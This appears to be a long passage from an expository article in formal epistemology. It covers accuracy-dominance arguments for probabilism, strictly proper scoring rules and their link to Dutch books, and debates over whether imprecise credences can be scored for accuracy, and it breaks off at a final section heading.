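It remains to show that no rival dominates coherent credences. Suppose that c is coherent and that a rival g is at least as close as c to every possible world. For any point v, the squared distance from v to g minus the squared distance from v to c is linear in v, because the squared terms in v cancel. So g is also at least as close as c to every weighted average of the worlds. Since c is coherent, it is such an average, and its distance from itself is zero. The distance from g to c must therefore also be zero, which means that g is c.

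### Strictly proper scores

The argument depends on the choice of scoring rule. Suppose the penalty for a credence were its distance from the truth, without the squaring. Then (0.7, 0.6) would take a penalty of 0.9 if it rained and 1.1 if it didn't, the same as (0.55, 0.45). No pair of credences in rain and no rain could dominate any other, because the penalties in the two cases always add up to 2. With three propositions of which exactly one is true, incoherent credences can even dominate coherent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a credence of 1/3 in each takes a total penalty of 4/3 whichever proposition is true, while a credence of 0 in each takes a penalty of 1.

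What this absolute score lacks is strict propriety. Write s(1, x) for the penalty on a credence of x in a truth and s(0, x) for the penalty on a credence of x in a falsehood. The rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, the expected penalty

p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

is lowest when x = p and at no other value. Predd and colleagues illustrate this with someone whose credence is 0.6. By the Brier score, this person expects a penalty of 0.24 for 0.6 and 0.2425 for 0.65, so the actual credence looks better. By the absolute score, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, and a credence of 1 would bring the expected penalty down to 0.40. Anyone who leans towards a proposition would thus expect to do best by becoming certain of it.

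The Brier score is only one of many strictly proper rules. Another is the logarithmic score, known in machine learning as log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the credence given to whichever of the proposition and its negation is true. Predd and colleagues proved the dominance theorem for every continuous strictly proper rule, with the penalties added up across propositions. Their proof keeps the projection but changes the measure of distance. For a rule s, let φ(x) be minus the expected penalty of a credence x by its own lights. Strict propriety makes φ a strictly convex curve, one that always bends upwards. The new distance from x to y, called a Bregman divergence, is the height of the curve at y above the tangent line drawn at x:

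d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

For the Brier score, φ(x) = x² − x and d(y, x) = (y − x)². Other rules give other divergences, but each satisfies a version of the inequality above, which is enough for the proof.

### The same line yields the bets and the better credences

The geometry also gives a Dutch book. Let δ be the step from the nearest coherent credences to the agent's own, which in the example is (0.15, 0.15). Suppose the agent bets at its own credences, and the bookie sells it δᵢ tickets on each proposition i (or buys them, if δᵢ is negative). Here the agent buys 0.15 of a rain ticket at $0.70 and 0.15 of a no-rain ticket at $0.60. It pays 19.5 cents and gets back 15, so it loses 4.5 cents whether or not it rains.

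That the loss matches the 0.045 saved in accuracy is no coincidence. Some algebra shows that, in every world,

(Brier penalty saved by moving to c\*) = 2 × (loss on the bets) − |δ|².

The loss is at least |δ|² in every world, so the saving is too. In the picture, a line drawn across the path from the agent's point to the coherent segment separates the agent's point from all the coherent credences. The tilt of the line determines how many tickets of each kind the bookie should trade, and the path leads to the dominating credences. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) accordingly presents de Finetti's betting test and his penalty test as equivalent definitions of coherence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, report a similar equivalence for a large class of strictly proper scores.

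Despite the shared mathematics, the arguments need different premises. The accuracy argument does not assume that credences fix betting prices, so it applies to an agent that never bets, and to propositions that nobody could settle a bet on. It also avoids Hedden's problem of how to calculate a fair price with weights that do not sum to 1. The coherent rival is better in every world, however one weights the worlds, so nobody has to calculate anything with the incoherent credences. But the argument needs new assumptions about what makes credences good and how to measure that goodness.

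The theorem of Predd and colleagues assumes that the inaccuracy of a whole belief state is the sum of the penalties for its parts, which is a counterpart to the package assumption. But one might think getting everything right is worth more than the sum of getting each thing right. *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) shows that the theorem does not need this assumption. If a strictly proper score is continuous on the coherent credence functions, then for every incoherent function some coherent one scores better in every world. Pettigrew had announced this result with a faulty proof, and Michael Nielsen independently found a correct one at about the same time as Pruss.

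Pruss's proof plots each credence function by its scores instead of its credences, with one axis for each possible world and the function's penalty in that world as the coordinate. Under strict propriety, a coherent function p has the lowest average penalty when the average is weighted by p, so for every p, an incoherent function's point lies on the worse side of a flat boundary. Pruss deduces that some mixture of coherent functions' points has lower penalties than the incoherent function's point in every world, and then that a single coherent function does at least as well as the mixture.

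The last step requires continuity or a condition close to it. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Pruss constructs a strictly proper score whose values for coherent functions lie on two separate arcs. An incoherent function can then have a score in the gap between the arcs without any coherent function dominating it.

### Does strict propriety assume the conclusion?

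The strength of the accuracy argument depends on how well its scoring rules can be justified. Joyce's 1998 paper derived the result from several conditions on measures of inaccuracy. Patrick Maher replied that Joyce's defence of the convexity condition supported only a weaker condition, under which the theorem is false. Joyce later conceded that the conditions were not all well justified and were stronger than necessary.

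Joyce's later defence of strict propriety relies on the idea that rational credences should not undermine themselves. He calls credences modest if someone who holds them expects other credences to be more accurate, which gives that person a reason not to rely on their own. He argues that a good scoring rule should not make clearly rational credences modest. Every coherent credence function seems to be rational in some situation, since a person could learn that the objective chances are exactly those numbers and know nothing else relevant. If so, under a good scoring rule, anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others, which is what strict propriety requires. Hájek objects that propositions about the chances themselves may not have chances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same could be true of propositions in ethics or mathematics.

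Joyce also proves a dominance theorem from a weaker premise, for sets of propositions of which exactly one is true. The score must be finite and continuous, must improve whenever credences move closer to the truth, and must not make any coherent credences inadmissible. In a note later added to the paper, Joyce corrects the last condition so that it also forbids any rival from tying with a coherent function in every world. The absolute score shows why the correction matters. Under this score, no pair of credences in rain and no rain dominates any other, so the score meets the original condition, but nothing dominates the incoherent pair (0.7, 0.6). The corrected condition excludes the absolute score because (0.7, 0.6) ties with the coherent pair (0.55, 0.45) whether or not it rains.

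The philosopher John Norton complains that strict propriety unfairly favors coherent credences. It guarantees that an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others, but gives no such guarantee for incoherent credences. Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, argues that the guarantee can be extended to incoherent credences, against the obvious reply that they do not produce sensible expectations. An agent can value an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each further improvement, multiplied by its credence that it will get at least that improvement. With coherent credences, this is ordinary expected utility. The agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 still values a rain ticket at $0.70 and a no-rain ticket at $0.60. But the two together have a worst outcome of $1 and no possible improvement, so the agent values the pair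 at $1 and refuses to pay $1.30. It escapes the Dutch book by rejecting the package assumption, and it always prefers an option that pays more in every world.

Suppose someone thinks that some incoherent credences can be rational. If they accept Joyce's point that rational credences should not recommend their own replacement, they will want it to hold for those incoherent credences too. That is incompatible with the dominance theorem, because if some coherent function were more accurate than an agent's credences in every world, those credences would recommend switching to it. So a consistent opponent of probabilism will reject one of the theorem's premises, such as strict propriety or continuity, or conclude that no score is a good measure of accuracy. They could also deny that every coherent function is rational, which removes Joyce's reason for requiring that no coherent function recommend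 its own replacement. Pruss concludes that the accuracy arguments give some evidence for probabilism, but not very much.

One way to answer Pruss is to defend a particular score on other grounds. In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), Pettigrew argues for the Brier score from the idea that inaccuracy has two parts: the distance between one's credences and perfectly calibrated ones, and the distance between the calibrated ones and the truth. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on six of them. The average Brier penalty is 0.25. Miscalibration accounts for (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. The other 0.24 is the penalty a calibrated forecast of 60% would have received for not distinguishing the wet days from the dry ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pettigrew's argument requires adding the two parts, and that other ways of combining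 them would not single out the Brier score.

The argument is thus most convincing to someone who already thinks that the Brier score, or something like it, is a good measure of distance from the truth. The theorem shows them a drawback of incoherence that they may not have noticed. The argument is much less likely to persuade someone who has a worked-out alternative and would measure accuracy differently.

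### Accuracy against evidence

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different problem in 2012, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the same numbers. An agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that dominates these by the Brier score has a credence in heads below 0.7. The agent can therefore guarantee a gain in accuracy only by adopting a credence in heads that differs from the chance it knows. Easwaran and Fitelson suggest that when credences fit the evidence, dominance should count against them only if some of the dominating credences fit it too. On that principle, dominance would not count against this agent's credences.

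The natural reply is that a credence of 0.6 in tails does not fit the evidence. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the chance of tails is 0.3, so the credences that match the chances are (0.7, 0.3). This seems right about the coin, but it derives the coherence of the agent's credences from the coherence of chances rather than from the dominance theorem. Defenders of the accuracy argument have tried to derive respect for evidence from accuracy. Pettigrew, for example, argues from accuracy that credences should match known chances. Christopher Meacham doubts that all these arguments can be combined, since they rely on different decision rules that may conflict.

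Aaron Bronfman pointed out that the best replacement may depend on the score. For some incoherent credences, there might be no single coherent function that is better by every reasonable score, so any change risks a loss by some of them. Joyce compares the agent to a Bostonian considering two theories of well-being. On both theories, life would be better somewhere in Australia, but on one Sydney is better than Boston and Coober Pedy is worse, while on the other the reverse is true. Joyce answers that only one score is correct in any given context, even if nobody knows which. The rain example avoids the problem for the two best-known scores, since (0.55, 0.45) beats (0.7, 0.6) by the logarithmic score as well.

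Dominance reasoning also assumes that the agent's credences do not affect what is true. Hilary Greaves and Michael Caie gave examples where credences do affect it. Suppose a mind-reader will make a proposition true if someone has credences of exactly 0.99 in it and 0.005 in its negation, and will otherwise make it true or false, whichever makes their credence in it less accurate. The incoherent pair is then nearly perfectly accurate, and any other pair is much less accurate. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the accuracy argument does not apply in such cases, and that probabilism therefore has exceptions.

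### Infinitely many propositions

The standard theorem covers only finite sets of propositions. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley 2022) examines infinite sets. If the set is countably infinite and the usual inaccuracy scores are extended in natural ways, every incoherent credence function is still at least weakly dominated by some coherent one, and strictly dominated if its score is finite in every world. But some coherent functions are then dominated too.

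Suppose someone has picked a whole number, and an agent gives credence 0 to each of the propositions that the number is at most 0, at most 1, at most 2, and so on. These credences are coherent if the axioms require additivity only for finitely many propositions at a time, as they do here. But whichever number was picked, all but finitely many of the propositions are true, and the agent takes a Brier penalty of 1 for each true one, so its total penalty is infinite in every world. Someone certain that the number was 5 would have a finite penalty in every world, and would therefore dominate the agent.

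A stronger additivity axiom does not remove the problem. In another of Kelley's examples, the agent's credence that the number is at least N is 1/√(N + 1). These credences satisfy additivity for infinitely many propositions, but their squares add up to infinity, so the penalty is infinite in every world.

These cases damage the argument, which faults incoherent credences for being dominated and so needs coherent ones to be undominated. The damage is limited, though. Kelley proves that when exactly one of the infinitely many propositions is true, credences are undominated if and only if they are coherent. Sean Walsh had already shown the same for any countable set of propositions if the Brier penalties are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keeps the total finite. The problem seems to come from adding up infinitely many equally weighted penalties, and an agent with finitely many credences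 does not face it.

### One number for each proposition

All of these results are about belief states that consist only of credences. Pettigrew gives an example in which this restriction matters. Suppose that anyone whose credence in a proposition is above 0.65 also fully believes it. Suppose also that full beliefs have separate penalties, which are 0 for a true belief, 1 for a false one and something in between for suspending judgement. By moving from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.55, 0.45), the agent lowers the penalty on its credences by 0.045 but gives up its belief that it will rain. If it does rain, and the penalty for suspending judgement is more than 0.045, the agent's total penalty is higher than before. Pettigrew thinks that defenders of the argument can avoid this problem by treating a full belief as nothing more than a high credence. Otherwise the theorem may not settle which total state of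 mind is best.

The theorem does not cover imprecise credences. Predd and colleagues define a forecast as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each event, and Joyce begins by imagining an idealized believer with sharp degrees of confidence. The theorem therefore compares only credences, coherent or incoherent, that assign a single number to each proposition. In the rain example, these are points in the square. A credal set that gives rain the interval [0.4, 0.7] is instead the part of the coherent segment from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3). The Brier score is defined only for single points, so it does not assign a penalty to the set as a whole.

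The theorem does apply to each point in that interval separately. Each point is coherent, so no credence function dominates it, whether inside or outside the interval. The theorem therefore gives an agent no reason to narrow the interval to a single point. An accuracy argument that the agent should have had a single number in the first place would have to compare that number with the whole set. This requires a way of scoring sets, and several impossibility results restrict what such a score could be like.

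## Whether accuracy can be measured for imprecise credences

Comparing an interval with a single number requires some measure of how far an interval is from the truth. A simple one starts from the midpoint. Suppose an agent gives heads an interval from a to b, with midpoint m = (a + b)/2. Its penalty could be the Brier score of the midpoint plus k times the interval's width:

penalty = (m − v)² + k(b − a),

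where v is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A sharp credence has no width, so it keeps its ordinary Brier score. If k is positive, the agent pays extra for imprecision, and if k is negative, it gets a discount. The table gives the penalties for three beliefs centred on 0.5, which are the same for heads and for tails.

| Belief about heads | k = 0.1 | k = 0 | k = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
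| [0.05, 0.95] | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If k is positive, the midpoint of any interval dominates the interval, because shrinking the interval to its midpoint removes the penalty for width and changes nothing else. An agent would then do better with a sharp credence however little it knew about the coin. If k is negative, a narrow interval centred on any sharp credence strictly between 0 and 1 dominates that credence, so even an agent who knows that the coin is fair would do better to be imprecise. A negative k is also hard to accept in a measure of accuracy. With k = −0.1, the interval [0.8, 1] for a true proposition has a penalty of 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, which is better than the penalty of 0 for being certain of the truth. Only k = 0 avoids both kinds of dominance, and then every interval ties with its midpoint.

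Several theorems show that the same choice arises for a wide range of scores, not just for this formula.

### Why strict propriety fails for intervals

The accuracy argument for probabilism relied on strictly proper scores. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for interval forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, generalize the result. They prove that these six conditions cannot all hold:

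1. Imprecision: a belief state about a proposition is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, and every closed interval is a possible belief state.
2. Quantifiability: a non-negative real number represents how inaccurate a belief state is.
3. Extensionality: that number depends only on the belief state and on whether the proposition is true.
4. Continuity: similar intervals are similarly inaccurate.
5. Admissibility: if an agent regards one belief state as rational, it also regards as rational any state that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
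6. Strict Immodesty: a rational agent regards its own belief state, and no other, as rational.

"Rational" here means rational as far as accuracy is concerned, which sets aside worries about whether a belief fits the evidence.

Suppose two intervals have the same penalty if the coin lands heads. One of them must do at least as well as the other if the coin lands tails, so it is at least as accurate whatever happens. By Admissibility, anyone who holds the other interval and regards it as rational must regard this one as rational too, which Strict Immodesty forbids. So no two intervals can have the same penalty for heads.

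But the intervals cannot all have different penalties. An interval has two endpoints, so we can plot the intervals as the points of a triangle, whereas penalties lie along a line. Suppose we draw two separate routes through the triangle between two intervals with different penalties. Since the penalty changes continuously, each route passes through every penalty in between, so some interval on one route has the same penalty as some interval on the other. Sharp credences avoid this problem because they lie on a line, so there is only one direct route from 0.4 to 0.6.

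Dropping continuity does little to help, even though the condition seems more like a mathematical convenience than a truth about accuracy. A score might reasonably jump in some places, such as where an interval shrinks to a single number, but a score that met the other five conditions would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, because the argument works inside any region of the triangle, however small. Allowing infinite penalties does not help either, nor does switching to certain other models of belief, such as Dempster–Shafer functions, which can assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that a believer in imprecise credences who cares about accuracy has to give up either Strict Immodesty or the idea that inaccuracy is a single number.

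### Every interval scores like a number inside it

They recommend giving up Strict Immodesty. If Jules has a credence of 0.9 in rain and Jim has 0.901, Strict Immodesty implies that each should regard the other as irrational, which seems too demanding. Joyce defends the condition by saying that rational credences should not undermine themselves. But an agent's credences undermine themselves only if the agent expects some other state to be better, not just equally good. Joyce's argument therefore supports only Mild Immodesty, the condition that a rational agent always regards its own state as rational. The older, practical reason for insisting on strictly proper scores was that experimenters wanted forecasters to announce their real credences, and a forecaster who expects two reports to score equally well can announce either.

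Mild Immodesty allows some useless scores, such as one that gives every belief a penalty of 7, so Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler add three conditions. First, if every number in one set is closer to the truth than every number in another, the closer set must be more accurate. Second, adding numbers farther from the truth than anything already in a set must not make the set more accurate. Third, adding numbers at least as close to the truth as everything already in a set must not make it less accurate. They also assume that a belief state is irrational if another is more accurate whatever the truth. Together with the remaining conditions, these assumptions imply that every imprecise belief has the same score as some single credence within its range, both if the proposition is true and if it is false.

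For example, with k = 0.1 in the width penalty, the interval [0.05, 0.95] has a penalty of 0.34 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A sharp credence in heads of about 0.417 has the same penalty if the coin lands heads, and one of about 0.583 has it if the coin lands tails. Any sharp credence between those two has a lower penalty than the interval either way, because it is closer to 1 than 0.417 is and closer to 0 than 0.583 is. With k = −0.1, the interval's penalty is 0.16, and the matching credences are 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The interval then beats every sharp credence between 0.4 and 0.6, however the coin lands.

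The general proof follows the same pattern. Under the added conditions, an interval's penalty lies between the penalties of its endpoints. By continuity, some sharp credence has the same penalty as the interval if the coin lands heads, and some sharp credence has the same penalty if it lands tails. If these two credences differ, either the credences between them dominate the interval or the interval dominates them. The assumptions rule out both, because under Mild Immodesty every belief state is rational for the agent who holds it, and a rational belief state can't be dominated. So a single sharp credence must have the same penalty as the interval whether the coin lands heads or tails.

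That credence need not be the midpoint, but the score depends on nothing else about the set. Under the midpoint score, someone who has tossed a coin many times, judged it fair and has a credence of 0.5 gets the same score as someone who has never seen the coin and has the interval [0, 1]. An experimenter could not use such a score to find out which of these beliefs a forecaster held.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept this consequence because they think the precision of a belief should reflect the quality of the evidence for it, which is different from its accuracy. In their example, Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs are equally accurate, but Alison's is better supported. If precision works like this, accuracy alone does not determine how precise an agent's beliefs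 should be.

### The mystery coin

Schoenfield reaches a similar result by a different route and uses it against the view that poor evidence requires imprecise credences. The argument targets the interval [0.05, 0.95], which this view recommends for heads on the mystery coin. It relies on Permission, the principle that a belief state cannot be required if, on every acceptable measure of accuracy, some other state is at least as accurate in every possible world. Someone who derives all the norms of belief from the pursuit of accuracy should find this hard to deny, because that pursuit could not explain why an agent had to choose one state over another that is never less accurate.

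Schoenfield first assumes that accuracy is a number and places three conditions on it:

1. Extension: for sharp credences, the measure agrees with some plausible and continuous measure of their accuracy.
2. Boundedness: scores run from 0 for certainty in a falsehood to 1 for certainty in a truth.
3. Probabilistic Admissibility: no belief state dominates a set of coherent credence functions, even weakly.

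Suppose the interval's accuracy is r if the coin lands heads. As a sharp credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads takes every value from 0 to 1, so some sharp credence also has accuracy r in that case. If that credence and the interval differed in accuracy when the coin lands tails, the more accurate one would weakly dominate the other, which Probabilistic Admissibility forbids. The two are therefore equally accurate however the coin lands, so by Permission, nothing can require the interval.

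The logarithmic score is unbounded, since it gives an infinite penalty to a credence of 0 in a truth. But Schoenfield notes that the proof also works under a weaker condition than boundedness, namely that for every imprecise state, some sharp state is more accurate and another is less accurate. The logarithmic score can meet this condition provided the intervals have finite penalties.

The proof depends mainly on Probabilistic Admissibility, a condition Schoenfield takes from the opposing view. Many defenders of imprecision think that, for each credal set, there is some evidence that requires it. If so, no credal set should have an alternative that is more accurate no matter what is true. The proof is therefore an objection to people who already accept that view, and it makes no assumption about whether scores are strictly proper.

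A defender of imprecision might reply that a single number is the wrong way to measure the accuracy of an imprecise belief. Schoenfield's other proof avoids this objection by allowing accuracy to be anything. It keeps Probabilistic Admissibility and adds Strong Extensionality, the condition that a belief state's accuracy depends only on which propositions are true and what values the state gives each of them. An agent with [0.05, 0.95] for heads has the same interval for tails. However the coin lands, the agent gives that interval to one truth and one falsehood, so the agent's accuracy is the same either way. This is also true of an agent with a sharp 0.5. If the interval were more accurate than 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both and would dominate a coherent credence, which Probabilistic Admissibility rules out. So the interval is never more accurate than 0.5, and Permission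 again rules out a requirement to have it.

### Ties and dominance

These results are much weaker than the theorem about incoherent credences, which guarantees that an agent becomes more accurate if it switches to the right coherent ones. An agent that moves from [0.05, 0.95] to 0.5 only gets a belief that scores the same for accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't justify requiring the interval, but it also gives the agent no reason to abandon it.

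The proofs could not have shown that sharp credences dominate imprecise ones, because Probabilistic Admissibility assumes that nothing dominates a coherent credal set. Someone who thinks imprecise credences are always irrational can reject that assumption, for instance by adopting a width penalty with a positive k, so that each interval's midpoint would dominate it. But they would need a reason to count width as inaccuracy, and an opponent who regards imprecision as the right response to poor evidence will not accept one. The case for strictly proper scores does not provide such a reason, since those scores were designed to compare single numbers.

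Schoenfield argues that the tie is nonetheless a problem for the weaker view that evidence merely permits imprecise credences. Reversing the roles in the proof about non-numerical accuracy shows that the sharp 0.5 is never more accurate than the interval. Permission then implies that nothing can require the sharp 0.5, not even the knowledge that a coin is fair. That contradicts the Principal Principle, the norm that credences should match known chances. Someone who opposes all imprecise credences can avoid the contradiction by rejecting Probabilistic Admissibility for credal sets, but that option isn't open to someone who thinks every credal set is sometimes permissible, because they need each set to be undominated. An accuracy-centred philosopher who wants to keep the Principal Principle should therefore deny that imprecise credences are permissible for the mystery coin.

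In a footnote to *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, Berger and Das suggest a reply. If an agent knows that a coin is fair and still has the interval [0.05, 0.95], most of the functions in its credal set violate the Principal Principle. If there are good accuracy arguments for that principle, they count against each of those functions, and so against a set that contains them. This reply also assumes that a set inherits the faults of its members, which is plausible if a credal set is like a committee. If the reply is right, a belief state's overall accuracy no longer settles whether an agent may hold it. Philosophers who never thought accuracy was the only source of norms have an easier answer. They can reject Permission and use the evidence to break the tie, in favour of 0.5 for the fair coin and the interval for the mystery coin.

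Even if Schoenfield's argument works, it does not imply that agents should have sharp credences about everything. Schoenfield finds it implausible that the evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would be the next president called for a credence such as 0.63451. Alternatively, it could be indeterminate which attitude an agent has or should have. Such indeterminacy may differ from having one definite attitude that a set of functions represents.

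### More than two possibilities

The proof with numerical scores depends on having only two possibilities. If a credal set and a sharp credence function tie when a coin lands heads and differ when it lands tails, one dominates the other. But if the agent also has views about whether the coin is fair, there are four possibilities. The credal set could then tie with the sharp function in one, do better in another and do worse in a third, so neither would dominate. A defender of imprecision could therefore accept the result for simple cases and deny it for the more complicated beliefs that people actually have.

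Berger and Das try to close this gap. They first consider the accuracy of an agent's attitude to each proposition separately, and use an argument much like Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's to match every interval with an equally accurate single number. They then assume that the accuracy of the whole state depends only on the accuracy of these attitudes. So for any imprecise state, over any number of possibilities, there is a list of sharp credences that matches its accuracy in every world. But those sharp credences may not be coherent.

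Suppose an agent has no idea about the bias of a four-sided die and gives each side the interval [0, 1]. Some precise credence x is exactly as accurate as that interval, whether or not the side comes up, so the agent's beliefs are exactly as accurate as a credence of x in every side. Those credences are coherent only if x is 1/4. For a five-sided die of unknown bias, x would have to be 1/5. If the accuracy of [0, 1] depends only on the interval and on whether the proposition is true, x is the same for both dice, so for at least one die the agent's imprecise beliefs are exactly as accurate as incoherent credences. Some coherent credences dominate the incoherent ones, and therefore dominate the imprecise beliefs too.

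The midpoint score sets x at 0.5, which gives a tie for a coin but not for a four-sided die. An agent with [0, 1] for every side of the die takes a total penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1 whichever side comes up, while an agent with a sharp credence of 0.25 in each side takes 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

This is a dominance argument against some imprecise beliefs, and it is the most serious of these results for anyone defending imprecision on grounds of accuracy. It depends heavily on the assumption that the accuracy of the parts fixes the accuracy of the whole. Suppose instead that a credal set gets the Brier score of the average of its members. The set of all probability functions then averages to 0.25 for each side of the four-sided die and 0.2 for each side of the five-sided die. Both sets tie with coherent credences, so nothing dominates them. This score violates Berger and Das's assumption because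 it treats [0, 1] as 0.25 on one die and as 0.2 on the other. But intervals only summarize a credal set, so a defender of imprecision has some reason to deny that accuracy must depend on them alone.

Berger and Das consider a related objection, that accuracy does not explain why the members of a credal set should be coherent. Suppose a set contains the coherent functions that give heads and tails values between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding an incoherent function that gives 0.8 to both does not change the intervals for heads and tails, so on their assumption it does not change the set's accuracy either. They answer that an agent should include a function only if it could be rational to have that function as one's credences in some situation. This rules out the incoherent function, but it again judges a set by something other than its overall accuracy, and they have to restrict Permission to accommodate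 it.

### Accuracy that is not a single number

Joyce defends both imprecise credences and the accuracy argument for probabilism. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report from conversation that he responds to the impossibility result by rejecting Quantifiability for imprecise beliefs. If an agent's credence is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. One could develop this idea by defining an interval's inaccuracy as the set of its members' penalties. If the coin lands heads, the inaccuracy of a credence of [1/3, 2/3] in heads is then the set of Brier penalties from 1/9 to 4/9.

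The impossibility proof no longer works, because it assumed that for any two belief states, one does at least as well as the other if the coin lands tails. Sets of penalties can't always be ranked this way. Whichever way the coin lands, the penalties for [0.2, 0.8] run from 0.04 to 0.64, and those for [0.3, 0.7] run from 0.09 to 0.49. The wider interval has both the lowest and the highest penalty, so neither interval is clearly more accurate.

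This allows imprecise credences but gives no one an accuracy-based reason to have them. Schoenfield's result about non-numerical accuracy still applies, so an interval centred on 0.5 is never more accurate than 0.5. Berger and Das extend the point to any number of possibilities. For example, giving every side of a die the same interval is never more accurate than giving each side the same sharp credence. A defender of imprecise credences could say that the imprecise and sharp states are incomparable in accuracy rather than equally accurate, but an agent choosing by accuracy alone would still have no reason to choose the imprecise one.

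Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that sharp credences can be hard to score too. Someone who strongly believes that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany is accurate about the first and inaccurate about the second. Combining the two into an overall score seems to require a judgement about how much each matters. If indeterminacy is a reason to abandon numerical scores for intervals, this need for judgement looks like a reason to abandon them for sharp credences as well. But existing accuracy arguments for probabilism rely on those scores, so Joyce's response threatens the argument he wants to keep.

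Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also propose a score that uses a pair of numbers instead of one. As Berger and Das present it, the lower ends of two intervals determine which scores better, and the upper ends only break ties. Every interval can then have its own score, but some of the rankings are strange. For a true proposition, a sharp credence of 0.5 scores better than the interval [0.49, 1], because 0.5 is higher than 0.49 and the upper ends are therefore ignored.

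### Weighing two kinds of error

Jason Konek uses numerical scores that allow some imprecise credences to score best. He sets a credal set's penalty at α times the penalty of its most accurate member plus (1 − α) times the penalty of its least accurate member. Konek interprets a higher α as meaning that the agent cares more about avoiding error and less about seeking the truth.

For an interval that extends a distance d on either side of 0.5, the penalty is the same for heads and tails:

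α(0.5 − d)² + (1 − α)(0.5 + d)² = 0.25 − (2α − 1)d + d².

If α is 0.5 or less, the penalty is lowest when d is 0, so the sharp credence dominates every interval around it. If α is more than 0.5, as Konek proposes, the penalty is lowest when d = α − 0.5, which gives the interval [1 − α, α]. With α = 0.75, the interval [0.25, 0.75] has a penalty of 0.1875, while a sharp 0.5 has 0.25. So the same choice arises for Konek's score as for the width penalty. Berger and Das point out that Konek's score allows an imprecise state to dominate a coherent sharp one, and that the accuracy argument for probabilism needs coherent sharp credences to be undominated.

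The favoured width also depends on α when it should depend on the evidence. With α = 0.75, the interval [0.25, 0.75] beats 0.5 whether the agent knows the coin is fair or knows nothing about it. Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, makes this complaint about Konek's approach, arguing that it ties the amount of imprecision to what the agent values, whereas the usual examples tie it to evidence about chances. Konek uses different decision rules for initial and later credences, but Carr sees no clear justification for the division.

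### Closeness to chance

Carr's own proposal is to measure accuracy as closeness to the objective chance rather than to the truth. This avoids a problem with applying ordinary distance to intervals. An interval would be as far from the truth as its nearest member, just as someone's distance from a park is their distance from its nearest edge. The interval [0, 1] contains both 0 and 1, so it would always be at distance zero from the truth, and everyone should then be maximally imprecise about everything they did not know for certain. Carr's proposal also has some intuitive support. Suppose an event has a 0.3 chance of happening, Avital's credence in it is 0.3 and Ben's is 1. Even if the event happens, there is a sense in which Avital had the correct credence and Ben did not.

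Suppose the evidence allows only three chances of heads: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A credal set containing all three always has a member that matches the chance exactly. Carr's rule first compares belief states by their most accurate members. This eliminates any set that leaves out a possible chance, because the set would have no exact match if that chance were the real one. The rule then compares the remaining sets by their least accurate members, which eliminates sets that are wider than necessary. For example, if the chance is 0.8, including 0.1 as a fourth member increases the distance between the chance and the least accurate member from 0.6 to 0.7. The surviving sets range over exactly the chances that the evidence leaves open, as defenders of imprecise credences want.

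The argument for imprecision depends on ranking a set first by its most accurate member. If the rule compared the least accurate members first, a sharp credence of 0.5 would win, since it is never more than 0.3 from the real chance. Someone who worries more about large errors could reasonably choose that order.

Chances also change over time. If someone has already tossed a fair coin out of sight, the chance of heads is either 0 or 1, so the rule requires an interval from 0 to 1, although 0.5 still seems right. If an oracle has revealed that a fair coin will land heads, the chance is still 0.5, so an agent following the rule would ignore the oracle. Carr responds by judging credences against a sequence of chances at different times. It is unclear how this would work for questions that never had a suitable chance, such as those in mathematics. Carr offers the proposal as the best accuracy-based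 defence of the view that evidence sometimes requires imprecise credences, a view Carr doubts.

### Judging beliefs by guesses

In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* (2022), David Builes, Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield start from the problem that an agent who cares only about accuracy could switch back and forth between an interval and a sharp credence without new evidence if the two are always equally accurate. They propose evaluating belief states by the guesses they support instead of by a score. On this approach, moving arbitrarily from a sharp credence to an imprecise one is never rational, but moving from an imprecise credence to a sharp one can be.

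A simple choice suggests why moving from a sharp credence to an interval might differ from moving the other way. Suppose an agent must guess either that the mystery coin will land heads or that an event with a known chance of 0.6 will happen. With the interval [0.05, 0.95] for heads, neither guess is clearly better, so the agent may make either. With a sharp 0.5, the agent should guess the event. Someone who starts with 0.5 would therefore think the interval permits a bad guess, while someone who starts with the interval has no objection to guessing the event. This favours sharpness slightly more than a tie does, but it only permits the move to a sharp credence. It does not show that an agent who keeps the interval is making a mistake.

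### Rewarding honest reports of intervals

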